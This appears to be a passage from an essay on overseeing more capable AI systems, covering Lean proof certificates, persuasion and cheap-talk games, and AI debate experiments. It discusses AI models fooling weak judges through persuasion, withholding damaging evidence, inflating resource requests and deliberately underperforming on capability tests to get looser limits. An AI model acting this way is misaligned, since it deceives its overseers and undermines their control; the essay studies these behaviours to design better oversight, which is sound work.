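An unread page differs from a missing one, even though the overseer doesn't know what either says, because the overseer can read it given more time. The accountant will learn what is on page 6,212 by reading on, whereas the reviewer of the ten-second payment fix, who had not seen the server log, could never have learned from the code when the repeated requests arrived. The two cases are close, though. If the log had been one click away in the review tool, it would have been part of the available material, and failing to open it would have been a failure of reasoning. Anyone running an experiment on oversight therefore has to specify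 what the overseer could consult, as well as what the overseer read.

Limited time is often easier to remedy than limited ability. If the AI had found fraud, it could have cited page 6,212, and the accountant could have checked that page in two minutes. The accountant can't check a finding of no fraud this way, because no single page can show that all 10,000 are clean.

Mathematicians now face the same problem on a larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI had produced its 13 million lines in 11 days (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). At ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need about 18 years to read it. A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. OpenAI says its models spent an average of three hours on each result (Proofs and Prompts, 2026, *Human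 skepticism and formal verification*).

Even people who spend many hours on a proof may not fully understand it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through an early manuscript of the switching lemma for many hours as a new graduate student, until every step seemed right. When Fortnow began to present the details, the supervisor asked instead for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow had none. Fortnow properly understood the lemma only years later, through a different proof. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding some other famous results and relied on the authors and on others who, Fortnow hoped, had read the paper.

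An overseer who only has to decide whether a proof is correct does not need the intuition behind it and can have a machine check the proof.

### A proof that a computer has checked

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation. The hypothesis dates from 1999 and concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and asks whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm would need time 2^(cn).

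Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The factor log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI published the proof both as an ordinary paper and in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hales explains that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer because there are so many steps. Lean rejects a proof if any step breaks the rules. A Lean proof can build on the nearly 300,000 theorems in a shared library.

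An overseer can therefore confirm the theorem without understanding the algorithm or knowing why it works. Like "83 and 97", the Lean proof is a certificate, but it is far too long to check by hand. AI has also greatly reduced the work needed to produce such certificates. Hales reports that people needed about 20 years of work to write a formal proof, some 500,000 lines long, of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres.

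The AI still has a reasoning advantage, since the overseer could not have found or explained the proof, but that advantage no longer prevents the overseer from reaching a correct verdict. The main task left for people is to check that the formal statement means what everyone takes it to mean.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can go wrong. It gives two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

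That mistake is fairly harmless, because Lean would reject any attempted proof of the false statement. A statement that is true for a trivial reason is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote by mistake that the theorem applies to whole numbers n greater than 2 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so the statement can have no counterexample, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it, still labelled "Fermat's Last Theorem".

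Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did the human part of the check for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the formal statement, not the proof, and found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result. The statement's bound on the running time is weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper but still low enough to refute the hypothesis.

Szeider also worked out that even the version of the algorithm that achieves the paper's main bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions. No computer could store an input large enough to avoid this. Someone who read "the hypothesis is false" and expected faster software would have misunderstood the theorem, even though the theorem and its formal statement are both correct.

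Checking the statement can take a lot of work, because its meaning depends on the definitions it uses. Results about running time need a formal account of what a computer does at each step. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a claim that a computer can quickly carry out a certain combination of simple operations. The claim is so obvious that Fortnow did not mention it in an earlier account of the same proof, but it is very complicated to prove in Lean.

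Xena describes a more extreme example, in which the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and thought the proof was the best evidence that the theorem had been stated correctly. A badly garbled version would probably have been false, and so impossible to prove.

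Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one in the paper's title. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 papers whose code never states the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

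The overseer also has to run the check or rely on someone who has. Xena describes a review, requested by Anthropic, of 13 million lines of Lean code on Fermat's Last Theorem. The reviewer's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent the reviewer a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean itself has had at least one bug that affected its reliability as a checker.

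In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and does not claim to know that OpenAI's results are true without having studied them personally. If this is right, accepting the certificate still requires trust, but in Lean instead of the AI.

The move is still worth making because Lean applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it, and thousands of unrelated proofs have already tested it. An AI cannot get a proof accepted by being persuasive. But Friedman is right that knowing a proof is correct is not the same as understanding it, and OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

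The comparison between the formal statement and the intended one has no such protection, because it depends on judgement. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed version, without a mechanical check. An overseer who relies on an AI's description of what a theorem means is again judging claims in ordinary language, where a misleading description can deceive them.

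### Persuasive skill

An AI can also win approval through persuasive skill, the ability to get an overseer to accept a conclusion whether or not it is true. This skill doesn't require better evidence or better reasoning about the question.

In Wang's experiment with school arithmetic, training against the weaker judge made the model worse at solving the problems but better at getting its answers past the judge.

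Consultancy can be used to measure persuasive skill, because the AI has to argue for wrong answers as often as right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so 75% of its verdicts are correct. After the AI has practised on this overseer, the overseer accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, and only 52.5% of its verdicts are correct, which is close to chance. A clearer explanation should mainly help right answers, but here acceptance rose by 5 points for right answers and 50 points for wrong ones.

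Persuasion is arguably a form of reasoning about the overseer, since the AI has to work out what this particular person will believe. It is separate from reasoning about whether the payment fix works or the records show fraud, and an AI could be excellent at it while knowing no more about the fix than the reviewer does. Persuasion also calls for different remedies. Giving the overseer the log or more time may not help much against an AI that is good at explaining away whatever the overseer finds. A certificate does help, because the overseer can multiply 83 and 97 and ignore everything the AI says about them.

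## Debate when the judge lacks facts

Few facts are as easy to check as the product of 83 and 97. The reviewer without the server log may have to learn what it shows from an AI with an incentive to get its fix approved. Economists have modelled this kind of situation since the early 1980s. They usually assume that the decision maker reasons perfectly, so missing information is the only obstacle to a good decision.

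### Silence as bad news

*Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which a seller knows the quality of a product, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the buyer does not. The buyer wants to buy as many units as the quality level, while the seller wants to sell as many as possible. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the quality is 3, for example, the seller can say "3" or "at least 2" but not "4".

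A seller with quality 4 will say so, because the buyer might buy less after hearing anything vaguer. A buyer who hears "3 or 4" can therefore rule out 4. A seller with quality 3 then has no reason to mention any lower level, so a seller who says "2, 3 or 4" must have quality 2. By the same reasoning, a seller who says only "from 1 to 4" has quality 1. Economists call this unravelling. The buyer learns the exact quality even when the seller's message is vague.

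An AI with the server log is in a similar position if it can attach the log to its payment fix but cannot alter the log. It would attach the log if the log supported the fix. A reviewer who knows that the AI has the log can therefore treat a missing log as a sign that the fix fails, and reject the fix without learning when the repeated requests arrived.

The reviewer has to do some reasoning to get this far, and Li and Schipper count the steps. In a simpler version of their game, the quality is either 2 or 3. Buying two units earns the buyer 16 points if the quality is 2 and 12 if it is 3, while buying three units earns 10 and 18. A buyer who hears "2 or 3" and thinks the two equally likely expects 14 points from either purchase. To see that two units is the right choice, the buyer has to realise that an exact message must be true, then that a seller with quality 3 will send one, and then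 that a vague message must come from a seller with quality 2. That takes three levels of reasoning, or seven when there are four quality levels.

Li and Schipper had people play 30 rounds, each with a new partner, and found that they reasoned further than people had in many earlier experiments with other games. But people who had learned the two-level game had trouble applying the lesson to the four-level one. Those who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning reasoned further in the game, though the difference was small.

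*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were right. An AI trained on an overseer's verdicts could likewise learn how that overseer responds to withheld information.

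Unravelling also requires the reviewer to know that the AI has the log. Suppose half of all fixes work, and there is a 60% chance that the AI has a log showing whether the fix works. The AI attaches the log if it supports the fix and withholds it otherwise. The reviewer then sees no log for any of the faulty fixes and for 40% of the working ones, so a missing log lowers the chance that the fix works from 50% to 29%, not to zero. Better reasoning will not help the reviewer distinguish an AI that is withholding a damaging log from one that has no log.

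A second adviser can make the reviewer's task easier. If another AI has the same log and wants the reviewer to reject the fix, one of the two will always have a reason to show the log, so the reviewer can read it instead of having to interpret its absence. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses when competition between advisers helps. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what the parties want and which facts matter may not need competition. For one who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition alone is generally not enough, but sufficiently opposed interests reduce the need for both sophistication and prior knowledge. If all the competing AIs earned a reward when the reviewer approved the fix, they would all withhold a damaging log, no matter how many of them there were.

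The economic case for debate with an uninformed judge depends on the debaters wanting opposite verdicts and on the judge being able to verify what they show.

### Claims that nobody can check

If the seller could lie, the buyer would learn nothing from a claim of quality 4, because every seller would make it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that nobody can verify and that don't themselves change anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a perfectly rational listener can learn from such claims.

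Suppose an AI needs computing time for a job. The AI knows how many hours the job needs, while the overseer knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The overseer wants to grant exactly the right amount, and the AI wants 10 hours more than that. If the overseer believed every request, the AI would add 10 hours. If the overseer then subtracted 10, the AI would add 20. The overseer therefore cannot trust exact numbers.

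The AI can have reason to tell the truth when its message is coarser. Suppose it may say only whether the job needs less or more than 30 hours. The overseer grants the midpoint of each range, which is 15 hours in the first case and 65 in the second. When the job needs exactly 30 hours, the AI wants 40, which is 25 away from both grants, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers the first grant for shorter jobs and the second for longer ones, so it tells the truth in both cases.

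Crawford and Sobel prove that cheap talk takes this form in general, with the informed party revealing only which of several ranges contains the truth. They also show that, under further assumptions, talk becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences become more similar. If the AI wanted only 5 extra hours, it could credibly distinguish three ranges, but the overseer would learn nothing from its messages if it wanted 25 or more.

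Suppose two debaters know a story that the judge has not read. Their preferences are directly opposed because each cares only about winning, and each can make any statement, true or false. Whatever rule the judge uses to turn statements into a verdict, the debaters face the same contest whichever of them is right. If both play as well as possible, the first debater therefore wins equally often in both cases, say 70% of the time. The judge is then correct in 70% of the debates where the first debater is right and 30% of those where the second is. If each is right half the time, the judge's overall accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

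Better reasoning would not improve on this, since the transcript contains no information about who is right. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari note that consulting several senders can help even when their information is unverifiable, as the economist Marco Battaglini showed. But his result concerns decisions with several dimensions, on which the senders' interests pull in different directions, and does not cover two debaters who want opposite verdicts.

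A judge who lacks the facts can still do better than 50% if a debater can show evidence that exists only when its claim is true, if the judge has some knowledge to check the claims against, or if the debaters are worse at arguing for falsehoods than for truths. The last two conditions are important in experiments because real judges always know something and today's models lie imperfectly.

### Knowing the AI's aims instead of the facts

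Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider a different remedy. In one of their examples, a weak monitor supervises a stronger AI without ever learning the relevant facts. It knows, however, how far the AI's preferences differ from its own, perhaps from reading the AI's written reasoning.

Their model has the same kind of preferences as the computing-time example, so their formulas apply to that example too. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in hours when the AI wants 10 hours too many and the overseer knows this.

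| What the overseer does | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Always grants 50 hours | 29 hours |
| Listens to the AI's cheap talk, then decides | 18 hours |
| Lets the AI decide | 10 hours |
| Lets the AI decide, up to a limit of 90 hours | 9 hours |
| Lets the AI decide, but charges it for each hour | 0 hours |

Letting the AI decide is better than listening to it, because the overseer can correct for a known bias only by discarding some of what the AI knows. If the overseer's only options are to grant 50 hours or let the AI decide, it should let the AI decide unless the AI wants more than about 29 extra hours. Beyond that point, the AI's bias does more harm than the overseer's ignorance.

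For the last row, suppose the job needs θ hours, and an AI that takes a hours loses (a − θ − 10)² points. If the overseer also deducts 20 points for each hour taken, the AI loses the fewest points by choosing a = θ, so the overseer gets the right decision without learning θ.

This solution works only if the overseer knows the AI's bias. If the AI wanted 25 extra hours and the overseer set the charge for 10, the AI would take 15 too many. The monitor may also be biased and use the charge to steer the AI towards what the monitor prefers. Bergemann and colleagues show that a human can prevent this by restricting the monitor to a carefully chosen menu of charges. The menu includes rewards for extreme actions, which the AI will sometimes take if the monitor misreports the AI's bias, and these actions harm the monitor more than misreporting could benefit it. The human needs to know only an upper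 limit on the monitor's bias. However, the model reduces misalignment to a single number that the monitor observes perfectly, and no current method of reading an AI's preferences is nearly that accurate.

Bergemann and colleagues also apply the logic of verifiable evidence to an AI's capabilities, which they say can be "concealed but not counterfeited". An AI can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one that is beyond it, so a good score is verifiable evidence of ability, like a server log that the AI cannot forge.

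Whether an AI will withhold evidence depends on how developers use its test score. In one model, a developer tests an AI and then limits its actions. If more capable AIs are better aligned, the ideal limit loosens as the score rises. No AI then gains by underperforming, and the developer does as well as if it knew every AI's abilities and preferences.

If more capable AIs are worse aligned, the ideal limit can instead become tighter as capability rises. In one of the paper's illustrations, where capability runs up to 1.0, an AI with capability 0.8 should have a limit of 0.78, while one with capability 1.0 should have a limit of 0.70. The more capable AI would then deliberately score 0.8 to get the looser limit. The developer can do no better than set one limit for every AI, so the tests become useless for setting limits. Unravelling works for the seller because a seller of a good product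 always gains by proving its quality, whereas an AI that expects a high score to reduce its freedom has a reason to hide its capability.

Debate avoids part of this problem. The judge does not need to discover what a debater wants, because the rules reward each debater for winning. Each debater also gains by revealing what its opponent conceals.

### Pixels and quotations

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, was a game of verifiable disclosure. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. The judge was a simple image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels.

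The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Some of the gain may come from the format, since the debaters had already named two digits and the judge only had to choose between them. But the debaters, who could not show false pixels, also had good reason to choose informative ones. If the image is a 7, a debater who calls it a 1 can reveal part of the long stroke, and the opponent can answer with a pixel from the bar at the top.

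Irving and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument about judges who reason less well than the debaters, but the judge in their pixel game lacked information. Most of the image was missing, so the judge could not have identified the digit by thinking for longer about the same six pixels.

Researchers then moved on to text, mostly using QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write a convincing argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Reading both arguments did not improve the accuracy of judges who had not read the whole passage, but reading extracts selected by people who knew it did. Later that year, the same group added a second round in which each side could reply to the other, and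 the judges again did about as well with the arguments as without them.

These results fit the theory of cheap talk quite well. Excerpts from the passage helped people who lacked it, but other people's claims about it did not. But the debates were very short, so they might also have failed because the honest side had too little room to expose a lie.

Michael and colleagues tested debate more fairly in 2023. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and could be sure the quotations were genuine. The human debaters could argue over several rounds. Judges reached 84% accuracy after debates and 74% after consultancies with a single expert. The debates were also about a third shorter.

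Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the mistaken verdicts in debates to errors by the honest debater, such as overlooking a decisive passage, and 52% of those in consultancies to the consultant keeping the relevant evidence from the judge. Ideal judges would have counted the missing evidence against the consultant's answer, but these judges often did not. Replacing GPT-4, which served as the expert in some sessions, with a more skilled human made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. One would expect this if having an opponent leads experts to use their skill to find evidence, while a lone consultant uses it to hide evidence.

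*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Software marked each quotation as verified if its words matched the story. Model judges without the story reached 76% accuracy after a debate, compared with 48% when they answered alone. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% alone. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further, even though the optimisation procedure did not use the correct answers.

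Later in 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a model to win debates against copies of itself, again on reading comprehension. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they report that this training raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain. The debaters were based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, a much more capable model. The debaters' advantage over the judge came from having the story, which makes this an unusually clear case of an information advantage. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped much less in the tasks where their judge could see everything.

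Verified quotations explain much of the success of these experiments, because they give the judge evidence for some of the debaters' claims. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain left the crew willingly. A debater who claims that the captain was forced to leave can quote the line "they put me in the boat". Because the quotation is verified, the judge knows that the line is in the story and does not have to trust the debater on that point.

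But the check confirms only that the quoted words are in the story. The captain may have been lying, and the debater may have left out a later confession. The judge has to rely on the other debater to quote it. Quotations cannot prove some claims, such as the claim that nobody in the story ever saw the captain again. A single quotation could refute that claim, so if the opponent offers none, the claim is probably true. The buyer makes the same inference about a vague seller, but the judge needs fewer steps because the judge already knows that the opponent has read the story and wants to win.

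### When the judge chooses what to check

In the reading experiments, the debaters chose which evidence to verify. A small experiment published in 2026 gave that choice to the judge. The experimenter used an AI to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, so that no model could have learned the facts in training. The AI also wrote 106 questions that required combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could read the description.

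The judge could not see the description, but it could ask another copy of the same model whether the description supported a particular statement. This fact checker could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter varied the number of checks and used two judges, the same 70-billion-parameter model (70B) and an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters (8B). The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

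| Fact checks allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which is based on 39. Thirty-nine debates are too few to show that errors disappear. Even if the error rate had stayed at 5.3%, 39 independent debates would have about a 12% chance of producing no errors.

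Unusually, this design separates the information advantage from the reasoning advantage. Without fact checks, both judges had the same transcripts and no other evidence, so the difference between 1.9% and 18.6% reflects how well they reasoned. Adding fact checks changes only the information the judges have. The 70B judge was also the same model as the debaters, so apart from the debaters' instructions, only the description put it at a disadvantage.

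Both judges did worse with one, two or five checks than with none, which would not happen to an ideal reasoner. The experimenter read the debates in which checks had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one and found two kinds of failure.

In one kind of error, the fact checker wrongly rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater that the judge had asked it to check. For example, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed the penalty, so the right answer was "not addressed". The fact checker answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. This kind accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors.

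In the other kind, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and confirming it made the whole argument seem more reliable. About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors were of this kind. This reasoning failure appears only when the judge receives new information, so it is an example of how the information and reasoning advantages interact.

The experimenter was cautious about drawing conclusions for debate in general. The first failure may be mostly a flaw in the fact checker, and the second was already fairly rare in the 70B judge. The 8B model may be too weak to judge arguments reliably, and the 70B model may be too weak to construct wrong arguments that are subtle and convincing. The 8B judge also ran out of room for text when it asked many questions, so it has no result for 20 checks.

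The 1.9% figure also deserves caution. According to the theory of cheap talk, a judge with no evidence should do no better than chance when judging equally skilled debaters, yet this one was right 98% of the time. The right answers may have sounded more plausible, or the dishonest debater may have argued badly. The experiment did not test direct answering, so it does not show how much the debate contributed. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a debater trained to win by any means.

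A judge who lacks the facts usually also has little idea which ones matter, and so may use a limited number of checks on the wrong ones. A debater who has read the story knows what to quote, and the quotations can be verified. Similarly, in the pixel game, six pixels chosen by the debaters helped the judge far more than six random ones.

### Debates about unfamiliar facts

In most real disputes about facts, there is no single document that both sides can quote. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, recruiting some judges with mainstream beliefs and others with sceptical ones. Human judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after talking to two opposing AIs than after talking to one. Debate helped mainstream judges most, by up to 15.2 points on the COVID-19 claims, but it also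 made sceptical judges 4.7 points more accurate.

Rahman and colleagues also tried model judges. Those told to adopt a particular persona reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for humans and 69.8% for models without a persona. The models may have been trained on a lot of text about vaccines and climate, so this comparison does not show that they were better at judging debates.

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about less familiar subjects. The ten topics were scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three short turns, with no source for the judge to consult. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic, and half with a false one,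 such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

The 507 participants were divided among five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Among people who spoke to a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The improvement after debates is unlikely to be chance, but with about a hundred people in each condition, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

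Groups of judges did somewhat better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With more weight on confident judges' answers, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting before the debate helped little, so the gain came from combining judgements that the debate had already improved. Further discussion among the human judges did not help.

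Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. When judges had no instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In other trials, the researchers instructed judges to begin with a false belief. Debate sometimes corrected these judges, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 even less accurate.

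Carro and colleagues describe the gap between debaters and judges as one of general capability, but on these questions the human judges seem mainly to have lacked facts, which gave the debaters an information advantage. For example, a judge can't work out whether supersonic airliners carried passengers by reasoning for longer, but could find out from a short encyclopedia article. Carro and colleagues themselves say that the task is difficult because of its specialised content, not because it requires many steps of reasoning.

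The judges' scores before any debate support this reading. GPT-4o, a much older model than the debaters, got 86.4% right. Even Gemma-3-4B got 72.3%, far more than the human judges. A model of that size is unlikely to reason better than people do, so it had probably come across more of the relevant facts. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers made sure that about half of the people held false beliefs, but random guessing would have given them only 50%.

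Gemma collapsed after the debates for a different reason. The debaters often talked it out of the right answer, so it lacked the ability to evaluate their arguments, not the facts. The people gained more than most of the models, which is odd if capability is a single scale, since they were presumably furthest behind the debaters. The results make more sense if the people lacked facts but could follow an argument, while Gemma knew many of the facts but could not follow the argument. Carro and colleagues similarly explain why their model judges differed from those of Khan and colleagues. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

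It is less clear how people learned anything from debates without verified evidence. They may have known enough about aviation or biology to notice which account was coherent. The debaters may also have been bad at defending false claims. Carro and colleagues had to instruct them to keep to a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have started to agree with each other. An AI trained to win might not have this weakness, and the judges' gains could then shrink.

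Two further experiments would test whether factual knowledge explains the results. The first would give some human judges a short article on each topic instead of a debate. If they became as accurate as the commercial models, missing facts would account for most of the gap. The second would use events that happened after the model judges' training ended, so that the models started out as uninformed as the people.

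## The theory of debate for a judge who reasons less well

In the economic models, the judge reasons perfectly but lacks some of the facts. In the mathematical argument for debate that Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018, the judge can instead read the whole question but can do only a little reasoning, while the debaters can compute without limit. The argument has three premises: the judge has everything the answer depends on, the judge can correctly check one final step, and both debaters play as well as possible.

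### A game with four coins

Four coins lie on a table. Two players take turns removing one or two of them, and whoever takes the last coin wins. One debater, the claimant, says that the first player can force a win. The other, the challenger, disagrees. They settle the question by playing the game, with the claimant going first.

The game is small enough to work out by hand. If the claimant takes two coins, the challenger takes the other two and wins. If the claimant takes one, three are left, and whether the challenger then takes one or two, the claimant can take the rest and win. The claim is therefore true. With three coins it would be false, because the challenger could take whatever remained after either opening move.

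For four coins, the claim has this form:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂) = 1

In words, there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂ that makes the judge say yes. The question q includes the rules and the number of coins. H is the judge's procedure. It returns 1 (yes) if all the moves were legal and the claimant took the last coin, and 0 (no) otherwise.

The judge needs no strategy. The judge sees a single game, such as one where the players take one coin, then one, then two, and notes who finished it. That game is evidence about the games nobody played, because a good challenger would have replied differently if another reply could have won. The judge would learn very little from a win over a poor challenger. A game of sixty moves with two options at each can be played in about 10¹⁸ ways, but the judge would still read only sixty moves.

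Irving and colleagues give an everyday example in which two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of objections rather than listing every advantage of each place, and they stop when one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind.

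### How a short debate settles a long computation

Longer debates let the same judge decide harder questions. In the table, the judge always works in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps the judge takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

| Statements before the verdict | Condition for a yes | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
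| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| A polynomial number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A machine with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it could run for about 10³⁰ steps before repeating a state.

Two debaters can settle what such a machine will do by repeated halving. The claimant states the machine's final state and its state halfway through. If the final state is wrong, at least one half of the run contains an error. The challenger picks that half, the claimant states its midpoint, and they continue. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it by applying the machine's rules once. The same method works for any polynomial amount of memory, so a polynomial-time judge can decide any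 problem in PSPACE. The judge can't decide problems outside PSPACE this way, because a computer could search all possible debates in polynomial memory by exploring one branch at a time.

Irving and colleagues apply halving to counting primes. Suppose the claimant says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Asked to split the count, it says there are four up to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16. The challenger disputes the second figure. The claimant then says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and the challenger disputes the two. Next the claimant says that one of 13 and 14 is prime, and one of 15 and 16. The challenger disputes the second claim, so the claimant has to say that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and notice that 15 is 3 times 5.

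The proof does not supply facts missing from the question. H receives the question and the debaters' moves, and it can check those moves only against the question. Suppose the question about the ten-second payment fix includes the code but not the server log. Whether repeated requests arrive after five seconds or after thirty, H gets the same question, so it must give the same verdict on the same moves, however many rounds the debate has. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to reveal parts of a question that is too long for the judge to read, but only where the revealed part cannot be a lie. In experiments like their pixel game, they substituted an information advantage for the debaters' reasoning advantage.

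### Honest debaters with limited computing power

To win the argument about primes, the challenger had to know the right count in every range. That is easy for numbers up to 16, but for 300-bit numbers the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10⁴⁵ steps. This doesn't affect the proof, which assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real challenger that could not count the primes, however, would have to guess which half of a range to dispute.

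In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, a version of debate that works with debaters of limited computing power. One debater writes out a complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge. The opponent looks for a faulty step, and a person checks only the step it names. An honest opponent can always find a fault if there is one by checking the steps in order, so it needs roughly as much computation as checking the argument once.

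The drawback is that someone has to write the complete argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI submitting a software change would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method also covers fewer problems, because some arguments are too long to write out. For example, nobody could write out a count of all the primes up to 300 bits one number at a time.

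Recursive debate, in which the debaters expand only the part they disagree about, is much shorter. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a reviewing AI says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI traces the function step by step. The reviewing AI disputes one call to a software library, the coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing AI replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number. Recursion reduces a large reasoning problem to one small fact, but the judge still needs a way to find out that fact.

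### Obfuscated arguments

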